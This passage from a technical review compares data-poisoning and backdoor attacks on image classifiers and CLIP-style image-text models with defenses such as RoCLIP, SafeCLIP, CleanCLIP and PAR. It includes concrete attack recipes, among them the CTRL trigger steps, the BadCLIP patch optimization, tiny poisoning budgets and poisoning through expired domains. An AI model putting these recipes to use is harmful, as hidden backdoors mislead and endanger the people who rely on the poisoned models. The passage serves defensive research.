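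FUSE's results with adversarial training (10.8% accuracy) and autoencoder purification (12.2%) are harder to reconcile with earlier work. The adversarial training radius isn't stated, but accuracy on clean images was almost the same as in Zhu and colleagues' test at 8/255. Training at that radius teaches the network to resist changes of up to 8/255, including the change that turns a poisoned image back into the clean one, so noise within that limit should lose most of its effect. Autoencoder purification restored accuracy to at least 84.9% on every noise in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The two papers give the same accuracy with this defense for clean images (93.29%) and for error-minimizing noise (91.42%). At least one of them probably copied these figures from an earlier publication, in which case FUSE's own result may come from a different training setup. Both FUSE results are remarkable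 if they hold, but they need independent replication.

### Can the owner adapt to compression?

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), Liu and colleagues tested stronger noise from a data owner who had adapted to their compression defense. They concluded that this noise "falls short of being an ideal defense" for the owner.

The JPEG format helps explain why adapting is difficult. At quality 10, the standard rounding steps for the coarsest brightness patterns are 50 to 80, so noise of 8/255 can still affect those patterns. Most other patterns have steps well above 100, so rounding removes most of the noise in them. (These figures come from the format, not from the paper.) The owner therefore has to fit the shortcut into a few coarse patterns, where photographs also vary most. The owner also can't hide it in color differences, because the trainer might use grayscale instead. FUSE's results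 are consistent with this, since noise spread over all frequencies keeps some of its strength in the coarse patterns and loses the rest.

### The owner has to move first

An owner commits to the noise when they publish the image, and the trainer can choose a transformation years later. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations available to the trainer, the best the owner can do is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathrm{Acc}(t,\delta),$$

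where $\mathrm{Acc}(t,\delta)$ is the accuracy after training on the noisy images with transformation $t$. New research keeps adding to $\mathcal{T}$. This can raise the maximum but never lower it, and the owner can't change $\delta$ on copies that others have already downloaded. Someone who protected their photographs with error-minimizing noise in 2021 had no way to update those copies in 2023, when researchers showed that grayscale restores accuracy to 93%.

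*Adversarial Attacks for Good* makes the same argument about protective noise in general, and adds that claims of protection most often fail against an informed opponent. The four newer designs were tested mainly against existing defenses. A trainer who knew how FUSE works might do better, because its noise is similar for all images of a class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and averaging them would reduce the random variation in each pixel to about one brightness step, while the noise can reach eight steps. Fine patterns in the noise should then stand out against the blurry average picture, and the trainer could subtract them. This is only a calculation, and the coarse half of the noise would be harder to separate from the average picture.

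The trainer's advantage is limited because the trainer has to suspect that the images are protected and needs some clean test images to tell which transformation worked.

Owners can also reply that the noise is worth using even if a defense partly undoes its effect. Zhu and colleagues point out that the strongest defenses lower accuracy even on clean data. Their best defense against mutual-information noise reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training on clean images, so the trainer's model makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that it is a "practical victory" when noise made in less than a minute forces a trainer to use adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute and still doesn't recover full accuracy.

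This argument is good if the owner wants to make the data less attractive than other data, since a company with plenty of unprotected images may well skip images that would lower its model's accuracy by eight or ten points. It is much less convincing if the owner wants privacy, because a model that recognizes people 86% of the time has learned what the owner wanted to hide. The argument about compute is also weaker than it looks, because JPEG compression, which takes almost no compute, reached 76.7% accuracy against Liu and colleagues' own noise, while adversarial training reached at most 83.4%.

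### Pretrained networks

Most tests of unlearnable examples use a network trained from scratch, but in practice many people fine-tune a pretrained network, which depends less on the protected images. Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its earliest layers and trained the rest on CIFAR-10 images perturbed within a budget of 8/255.

| Noise | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, early layers frozen |
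|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.5% | 65.2% |
| Neural-tangent | 11.8% | 66.8% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.3% | 50.4% |
| Autoregressive | 13.9% | 64.1% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.6% | 55.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' own | 12.3% | 33.0% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which layers the trainer freezes. With autoregressive noise, it was 79.3% when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen, but only 12.4% when the last two were. Wang and colleagues explain that early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to coarse patterns, while the noise is relatively strong in finer ones. When frozen, these layers pass on little of the noise, so the later layers have to learn from the picture. In support of this explanation, the team found that the features of clean and noisy images stayed more than 98% similar through the first two blocks.

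An owner could make the noise on a pretrained surrogate. This held accuracy to 28% when the trainer used the same pretrained weights, but accuracy rose to at least 45% with other weights, even ones also trained on ImageNet. The owner would therefore have to guess which weights the trainer will download.

Wang and colleagues' own method avoids that guess by making the noise look more like natural texture to the early layers. While training the surrogate, they penalize differences between its early features on noisy images and a reference network's features on clean ones. They measure these differences by how strongly feature channels occur together, which describes texture regardless of where it appears. The method kept accuracy to 33.0%. But a trainer can respond by pretraining the early layers to recognize objects more directly, which raised accuracy to 47.2%, and to 55.3% in the strongest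 version.

Larger pretrained models may be an even greater obstacle. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of the image encoder in CLIP, a public image-text model, on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on clean images raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on FUSE's images, which were meant to be unlearnable, still raised it by seven points to 86.2%, and fine-tuning on images with any of five older kinds of noise raised it to at least 89.6%.

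## Does augmentation during contrastive image-text pretraining keep poisons out?

Augmentation kept out most poisons in the clearest test of its effect, but the test was small and used a trigger that random cropping easily removes. On 100,000 image-caption pairs, augmenting both the images and the captions cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of a patch backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP combine augmentation with breaking up or setting aside suspicious pairs. Augmentation can also help an attacker when contrastive training teaches a model to give augmented copies of an image the same features, because all the copies share any trigger that survives augmentation.

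### The contrastive loss

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right],$$

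where $\tau$ is a trainable constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The first term is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. The second does the same for each caption.

Suppose a batch contains a cat photo and a car photo with correct captions, and a deer photo that an attacker has captioned "a basketball game". The table shows the first term for $\tau=0.1$, using made-up similarities. The "share" is the fraction inside the logarithm.

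| Image | Cat caption | Car caption | Basketball caption | Share of own caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Deer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21% | 1.55 |

The deer accounts for nearly all of the loss. A small increase in the deer's similarity to the basketball caption lowers the loss 22 times as much as the same increase for the cat and its caption. Once the deer's similarity to the basketball caption reaches 0.5, its loss is only 0.07.

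People often use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labeled training images. They write a prompt such as "a photo of a basketball" for each class and pick the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. If the deer photo has moved close to captions about basketball, the model will label it "basketball".

### How few pairs an attacker needs

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They paired one target image with several captions, mostly taken from the training data, that mentioned the class they wanted. With three such pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, the model gave the target the chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisons succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, they put a 16×16 patch on many different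 images and paired them with captions about the target class. With 300 poisons in 3 million pairs, the backdoor worked about half the time.

The attacker has to vary the captions. Training can make a false pair more similar by moving the image's embedding toward the caption's or by moving the caption's toward the image's, and only the first helps the attacker. If the same deer photo appears with many different basketball captions, moving the photo's embedding is simpler than moving those of all the captions.

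A buyer of expired web domains could carry out this attack by putting the deer photo at addresses whose captions already mention basketball.

Carlini and Terzis didn't test augmentation as a defense. In their closest experiment, they varied the position of the patch and measured how similarly the model represented two patched images. With 75 poisons, a patch fixed in the upper left corner had a clear effect, while a patch in random positions had almost none. With more than 300 poisons, random positions worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. An attacker with enough poisons can therefore place the patch at random instead of relying on a corner that a random crop might remove.

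### How augmentation can help the attacker

In image-only contrastive learning, the model sees two randomly augmented copies of each picture and learns to give them similar features. With no captions or labels, the augmentation determines what the model treats as the same. *PoisonedEncoder* and *CorruptEncoder*, both from 2022, study attacks on this kind of training. *PoisonedEncoder* combines the target image and a picture from the attacker's chosen class into one poisoned image. One random crop may then show mostly the target and another mostly the class picture, and the model learns to give the two crops similar features.

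Removing random crops nearly stops a related attack but makes the model much less accurate. In *CorruptEncoder* (2022), the attack succeeded 2% of the time without random cropping, but accuracy was 31.1%. When both crops came from nearby parts of the image, the attack succeeded 0.9% of the time and accuracy was 56.3%. The choice of augmentation can therefore matter more than its strength.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed a trigger specifically to survive augmentation. Their attack, CTRL, works as follows:

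1. Take some images of the target class, up to 1% of the training set.
2. Separate each image's brightness from its color, and split the color into wave patterns like those in JPEG.
3. Strengthen a few chosen patterns slightly and rebuild the image. This adds a faint, repeating color pattern to the whole picture.
4. After training, add a stronger version of the same pattern to any image that the model should misclassify.

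A crop or flip leaves much of the pattern in place. To see why this matters, suppose the features of a triggered image are a blend of the features of the picture $x$ and the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$. If a plus sign marks the second augmented copy, the similarity that training increases is

$$\begin{aligned} f(x_*)^\top f(x_*^+) ={}& (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+)+\alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+)\\ &+\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+)+f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

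The first two terms match the picture with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term matches the trigger with the picture, which belongs to the target class, so training associates the trigger with that class without any false label.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected similarity between a triggered image from another class and a clean image of the target class is at least

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)},$$

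where $\epsilon$ measures how far the model is from giving two augmented copies identical features. The better the model learns to ignore augmentation, the smaller $\epsilon$ is and the stronger the guarantee for the attacker. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.4 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.55 at $\alpha=0.8$, but it falls below zero at $\alpha=0.95$, where the trigger drowns out the picture. In experiments, attack success also rose with the trigger's strength and then fell. The proof assumes that features blend linearly and that augmentation doesn't affect the trigger at all, so it describes an ideal case.

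The next table gives attack success with 1% of the images poisoned, for a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a standard image-only method.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.2% | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| CTRL | 85.3% | 68.8% | 20.4% |

The corner patch did no better than chance, so ordinary augmentation stopped it. CTRL succeeded under the same augmentation, and adding random noise of up to 16/255 to the training images didn't stop it. Noise of 25/255 cut its success rate to 16% but also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

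CTRL changes only color, so converting every training image to grayscale should remove its trigger. The augmentation in these tests converted only a fifth of the copies, and Li and colleagues don't report trying more. An attacker who expected grayscale could put the pattern in the brightness, where it would be easier to see.

Input mixing can still help against patches in image-only training. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) tested i-CutMix, the version of CutMix for training without labels. i-CutMix raised accuracy on patched images from 42.9% to 70.5% and cut the number misclassified as the target class from about 1,412 to 268. The paper's explanation is that pasted crops force the model to use the whole image instead of small patches.

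Ordinary CLIP training compares images with captions, not with augmented copies of themselves, so these results don't apply to it directly. They become relevant when a defense adds an image-only loss, as SafeCLIP does.

### RoCLIP: giving each image a different caption

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, introduced RoCLIP. It relies on the observation that early in training, a poisoned image is still far from captions of the attacker's class. If the model picks the most similar caption for a deer photo from a random selection, it will probably not pick one about basketball. The method has four steps:

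1. Fill a pool with random captions, equal to about 2% of the dataset.
2. Augment every image with random crops, flips, color changes, grayscale and blur. Augment every caption by replacing, swapping or deleting words.
3. In every third epoch, train each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. After each batch, add that batch's captions to the pool and drop the oldest ones.
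4. In the other epochs, train on the original pairs with the usual loss, still with augmentation.

The poisoned pairs therefore stay in the data for two epochs out of three, and augmentation is the only protection during those epochs. Using the pool more often protects better but lowers accuracy, because clean images also lose their own captions.

In the main test, Yang and colleagues trained a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder for 24 epochs on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%, or from 15 of 16 target images to 2. The success of a patch backdoor fell from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, though Yang and colleagues describe zero-shot performance as similar. The average over ten datasets fell from 10.4% to 9.3%.

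### Augmentation's own share

Yang and colleagues also tested the pool and the augmentation separately on 100,000 pairs. The last column gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the image encoder's features.

| Training | Targeted success | Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
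| Pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Augmentation alone gave most of the protection and was the only option that raised accuracy by more than ten points. It lengthened training by about 6%. Adding the pool took hardly any more time but lost more than half of the accuracy gain. If the targeted poisoning test also used 16 target images, the pool's apparent advantage there could easily be due to chance, because the 12.5% success rate with augmentation alone would be only two images, compared with none with the pool.

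The backdoor result may depend heavily on the patch's position, which was always the top left corner in both the poisoned and the test images. If a random square crop keeps half the area of a 224×224 image, a 16×16 patch in the exact corner stays whole in about one crop in 4,500, and at least part of it remains in only 6% of crops. A patch placed at random stays whole in about 47% of crops. These figures are calculated for an idealized crop because the paper doesn't give its crop sizes. An attacker who varied the patch's position would probably do much better against augmentation alone.

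The separate test didn't cover whole-image triggers. The full RoCLIP method cut the success rate of a faint blend from 28% to 0.33% and that of a geometric warp from 43.4% to 0.67%, but the pool may have accounted for most of the reduction. CTRL's success in image-only training is a reason to doubt that augmentation alone would have been enough.

The same paper tried adding image-only and text-only contrastive losses to ordinary training on poisoned data, a combination that *CleanCLIP* (2023) uses to repair models after training. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 75% to 25%, but that of backdoor attacks stayed at 49%. Backdoor attacks likely still worked because the image-only loss groups the patched images together, and the caption loss can then move the whole group toward the attacker's class. The later SafeCLIP paper cites this experiment as showing that the extra losses *increase*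 attack success, but the published numbers don't support that claim.

### SafeCLIP: keeping suspicious pairs apart

SafeCLIP comes from the same group. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, argue that a single pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack on CLIP, so a defense has to separate them before normal training begins. SafeCLIP does this as follows:

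1. Train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone for five epochs. The deer photo moves toward other animals, and the basketball caption toward other sports.
2. Train once on all pairs with the usual CLIP loss, but at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links broad groups of images and captions without binding individual false pairs.
3. Measure the similarity within each pair and fit two bell curves to the results. Call a pair safe if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher similarity.
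4. Train on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss and heavy augmentation. Keep training on the other images and captions separately.
5. After each epoch, measure the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

Grouping similar patched images in step 1 could help the attacker, as in CTRL. SafeCLIP tries to prevent this by matching each image with its nearest neighbor in a random pool of other images, instead of with a copy of itself. When Yang and colleagues removed nearest-neighbor matching, the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 0% to 12.5% on a million pairs and to 25% on two smaller datasets.

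On a million pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its poisoning rate was less than a hundredth of the original 0.05%. The table shows results for the full Conceptual Captions dataset of 3 million pairs, again with a ResNet-50. The poisoning rate was 0.05% for the targeted and patch attacks and 0.15% for the other two.

| Training | Targeted | Patch | Blend | Warp | ImageNet, zero-shot | Average of ten datasets |
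|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 18.2% | 18.6% |

SafeCLIP protected as well as RoCLIP and kept nearly all of the accuracy, but took about 30% more training time. The comparison may make RoCLIP look worse than it is, because RoCLIP trained for 24 epochs while the others trained for 48, and it used the pool every second epoch instead of every third. More training would have raised its accuracy, but according to Yang and colleagues, it would also have made the attacks succeed more often.

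None of the SafeCLIP experiments removes augmentation from the safe set, so augmentation's contribution to the protection is unknown. It could be small, because few poisons reach the safe set.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attack that puts triggers on images of the target class and leaves the captions correct, which is close to CTRL's approach. The attack never succeeded with up to 0.15% of the data poisoned. They say only that the triggers were patched onto the images and don't mention a trigger designed to survive augmentation, which would be a harder test.

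### Higher poisoning rates and newer defenses

SafeCLIP has trouble when there are many poisons. With 0.1% of a million pairs poisoned, targeted attacks succeeded 6.25% of the time. At 0.5%, the method could no longer separate most of the poisons from the clean pairs.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) retested both defenses at that higher rate and proposed a third, OTCCLIP. Like RoCLIP, it gives images new captions from a pool, but it compares regions of the image with individual words, because a single overall summary can miss a mismatched detail. The table shows attack success after pretraining on a million pairs with a ResNet-50.

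| Training | Targeted | Patch | Blend | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 93.25% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| RoCLIP | 56.25% | 11.7% | 23.7% | 26.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

RoCLIP's 56.25% conflicts with its original paper, which reported no successful targeted attacks at a 0.5% poisoning rate when the method used the pool every second epoch. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often their version used the pool, and they give the targeted poisoning rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, so the cause of the conflict is hard to determine.

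The OTCCLIP paper reports zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 10.5% for OTCCLIP, against 9.6% for ordinary CLIP, 6.6% for RoCLIP and 9.9% for SafeCLIP. The last three figures match those in the two earlier papers exactly, so they probably come from models trained under different attacks. OTCCLIP also needs extra computation to match regions with words, but the paper doesn't measure how much. When ordinary matching replaced OTCCLIP's, 12.5% of targeted attacks succeeded, but no experiment isolates the effect of augmentation.

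Another approach is to remove the poisons and train again. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned images have unusually few close neighbors in a trained CLIP model's feature space. This is because a random batch of 1,024 images seldom contains two poisoned ones. The researchers removed the 10% of images that stood out most and trained a new model on the rest. Most backdoors then succeeded less than 1% of the time, and accuracy changed little. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four high-end GPUs, but the method needs two training runs of about 100 GPU-hours each.

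In these tests, the number of poisons needed also varied by trigger. A patch on 0.01% of the images worked every time on a ResNet-50. The faint blend, the warp and the striped pattern needed about 0.1%, and at that rate worked 67% to 84% of the time.

Nearly all these defenses look for poisoned images or mismatched pairs. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) instead attacks through the text during pretraining. Cropping or recoloring the images would leave poisoned captions unchanged, so augmentation could protect against this attack only by changing the text.

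### Beyond a few million pairs

No published test of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP or OTCCLIP appears to use more than 3 million image-text pairs, and LAION-400M has more than a hundred times as many. The models in these tests are also weak. SafeCLIP's best zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.7%, compared with 79.2% for the public CLIP model that Cai and colleagues later fine-tuned on unlearnable images. Mismatched pairs might be easier to detect with a stronger model, but it might also memorize them more easily.

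Attack results suggest that larger datasets and models won't prevent poisoning by themselves. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 backdoor poisons worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although 75 poisons were somewhat less effective above a million pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with a million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million always did.

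Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on a dataset of 12 million pairs and report results consistent with those on the smaller one. They also found what looks like an accidental backdoor. The 3-million-pair dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the data, all with the same caption. They searched for a pattern that would make a public model, trained by others on the 12 million pairs, match any image to that caption. The pattern they found worked on 98.9% of ImageNet test images. This doesn't prove that the cakes were responsible, because such a search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model too. But repeated pictures with one caption are common enough on the web that a model can train on something much like a poison without an attacker.

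## Can augmentation repair a poisoned image-text model after training?

Augmentation can remove simple backdoors from a poisoned CLIP model if the defender has a trusted set of clean image-caption pairs. In the first tests, a patch backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, but only 10.5% of the time when the same fine-tuning included augmentation. The repair is much weaker against triggers that don't resemble the changes augmentation makes, and it mostly fails against a trigger designed to look like the target class to the model. It also works badly on models whose pretraining already used a similar augmentation loss.

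### How CleanCLIP works

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) start from a poisoned model and fine-tune both encoders on clean pairs. They keep the usual contrastive loss between images and captions and add a second loss that never compares the two. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $a_{jk}$ be the similarity between image $j$ and an augmented copy of image $k$, and let $b_{jk}$ be the same for captions. The full loss is

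$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{a_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{b_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_{jk}/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the augmentation loss, normally 1. AutoAugment alters the images, and small random edits to the words alter the captions.

Clean pairs never contain the trigger, so the caption loss can stay low while the false link between trigger and caption remains. The augmentation loss changes each encoder independently, which weakens the links between images and captions, including the false one. The caption loss then uses the clean pairs to restore only the true links.

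Measurements of the image features fit this account. Bansal and colleagues added a faint noise trigger to 500 images and measured how far each image moved in feature space, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 4. The average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.57 after the repair, compared with 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. The repaired encoder therefore mapped the triggered images close to the originals again.

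The main test used CLIP models that were pretrained on 3 million image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then repaired with 100,000 clean pairs. The table lists the two losses separately. The fourth trigger is a patch added to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, the target class.

| Fine-tuning | Noise patch | Faint noise | Warp | Patch, true captions | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
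|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18.3–19.3% |
| Caption loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Augmentation loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1–19.0% |

Augmentation clearly repaired the models here, and the caption loss kept them useful. They were weak models, but the method also worked on OpenAI's public CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in it by fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, again with 1,500 poisons. Repairing it with 250,000 clean pairs cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

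### BadCLIP: a trigger that resembles the target class

An ordinary trigger gives the repair an easy job, because the poisoned model places triggered images in a cluster of their own, far from the clean versions of those images. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, designed a trigger that doesn't need such a cluster. Their attacker has a copy of the public CLIP model and proceeds as follows:

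1. Start with a 16×16 patch, about 0.5% of the image, and place it on photographs of many things.
2. Adjust the patch until the clean model gives these photographs features close to captions about bananas.
3. At the same time, move their features closer to real banana photographs than to clean photographs of other classes.
4. Put the finished patch on 1,500 images, give them real banana captions, and fine-tune the model on these poisons and clean pairs.

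Steps 2 and 3 minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}+500\,\max\big(0,\;D_{\text{banana}}-D_{\text{other}}+1\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$ is the contrastive loss with banana captions, and the two $D$ terms are the distances to the banana photographs and to the other photographs.

The patch already resembles a banana to the image encoder, so the poisons have to change the model very little, and clean fine-tuning has little to undo. The clean set probably also contains photos of real bananas with correct captions, and training on those strengthens the features that the patch imitates.

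Liang and colleagues tried to repair the poisoned models with 100,000 clean pairs. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.8% to 92.5% with plain fine-tuning and to 89.6% with CleanCLIP. For an ordinary noise patch, success fell from 96.3% to 64.5% with fine-tuning and to 17.1% with CleanCLIP. Both parts of BadCLIP's trigger design mattered, because its success after CleanCLIP was lower when the attacker matched only the captions (74.5%) or only the photographs (65.2%).

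The main comparison doesn't include how often the finished patch fools an unpoisoned CLIP model. If it often does, part of BadCLIP's resistance doesn't come from poisoning, and a method that removes only what the model learned from the poisons couldn't bring the success rate to zero.

### CleanerCLIP: captions with altered meanings

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, argue that CleanCLIP's word edits leave a caption's meaning largely unchanged and so can't break a link this close to the real class. Their repair adds deliberately false captions. A program first reduces a caption to its subject, verb and object, so "a small dog chasing a red ball in the park" might become "small dog chasing red ball". It then replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns to make a false version, such as "small dog chasing blue ball". The replacements come from lists of 3,000 terms compiled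 with a dictionary database and ChatGPT. A loss added to CleanCLIP's trains the model to place each image close to its true short caption and far from the false ones.

Xun and colleagues planted six backdoors in the public CLIP model and used 500,000 clean pairs for each repair.

| Trigger | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
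| Faint noise | 68.7% | 40.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 80.1% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Warp | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Sample-specific | 50.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% |
| *Average zero-shot accuracy* | 59.2% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 52.7% |

The false captions helped a lot against BadCLIP, with almost no further loss of accuracy, but barely helped against faint noise. The repair used 3,000 of them per epoch against BadCLIP and 1,000 against the other attacks. A real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect, but could always use 3,000, because going from 50 to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

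More seriously, the attack and the repair apparently drew on the same 500,000 image-text pairs. If so, the clean set contained the untriggered original of every poisoned image, which few real defenders would have. This overlap may be why CleanCLIP did better against BadCLIP here than in Liang and colleagues' test, although the clean set here was also five times as large.

### Triggers that don't resemble the augmentation

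An attacker can weaken CleanCLIP without access to the model. Singh, Croce and Hein (*Perturb and Recover*, 2024) replaced the random noise in the standard triggers with simple structured patterns and repaired the models with 250,000 clean pairs.

| Trigger | Before repair | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.2% |
| Faint random noise over the image | 99.4% | 19.5% |
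| Patch of colored stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% |
| The word "Watermarked" in red | 95.6% | 42.4% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that augmentation removes a trigger only if it changes images in a similar way to the trigger, as *Neural Attention Distillation* had concluded about ordinary classifiers. Their best evidence is that CleanCLIP could remove a faint striped trigger after they added stripes to its list of augmentations, but still failed against the text trigger. Giving the augmentation loss more weight didn't help against the striped patch, even when the weight was high enough to lower accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had found that more weight steadily weakened the faint noise trigger.

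Singh and colleagues think CleanCLIP handles noise triggers because its augmentations include random noise, but AutoAugment's standard operations don't add noise. Some of them, such as posterizing and changing the sharpness, do disturb fine patterns, which may be enough to handle these triggers.

Strong augmentation can also make a caption false. After a horizontal flip, "a dog to the left of a chair" no longer describes the picture, and a color change can do the same to "a red car".

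Singh and colleagues' own repair, called PAR, therefore relies on a different principle. It pushes the model's features away from those of the poisoned model while the caption loss keeps the model accurate on clean pairs. If $S_I$ is the average squared distance between the new and the old image features, and $S_T$ is the same for text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_I\,\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\tau]+S_T\,\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\tau]\big).$$

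Here $\tau$ is a distance limit, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ sets each term to zero once the features have moved that far, leaving only the caption loss.

PAR reduced the attack success rate to 6.3% for the noise patch, 0% for faint noise and 18.1% for the text, with about the same accuracy as CleanCLIP. Some settings completely eliminated the striped patch's effect. PAR uses only mild augmentation (random noise and a very small cutout square), so a repair can do better than CleanCLIP without strong augmentation.

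### Repair depends on how the model was pretrained

Developers sometimes add CleanCLIP's augmentation loss during pretraining because it can improve accuracy. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that adding it makes the model much harder to repair later. They poisoned 0.05% of the pretraining data with a noise patch, tried to repair the models with 100,000 clean pairs at many learning rates, and looked for the most accurate model in which the backdoor worked at most 5% of the time.

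| Pretraining loss | Pairs | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 3 million | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Captions and augmentation | 3 million | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| Captions only | 6 million | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Captions and augmentation | 6 million | 23.9% | 13.1% |

On the larger dataset, the model pretrained with augmentation lost 45% of its accuracy when the backdoor was removed. The models in the table used a ResNet-50 image encoder. With a vision transformer, the losses were also large, at 41% after pretraining with augmentation and 30% after pretraining on captions alone.

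It is unclear why the backdoor survives fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model very little when it uses a loss the model has already minimized. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss that the model had not been trained on, based on sorting images into clusters, but the backdoor remained.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger will also struggle to tell when to stop fine-tuning these models, because they can't measure the attack's success rate. This did little harm after caption-only pretraining, since longer fine-tuning led steadily to a clean and accurate model. When pretraining included augmentation, however, the best model appeared partway through fine-tuning, and continuing could lower accuracy and strengthen the backdoor again.

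### Attacks and repairs from 2025 and 2026

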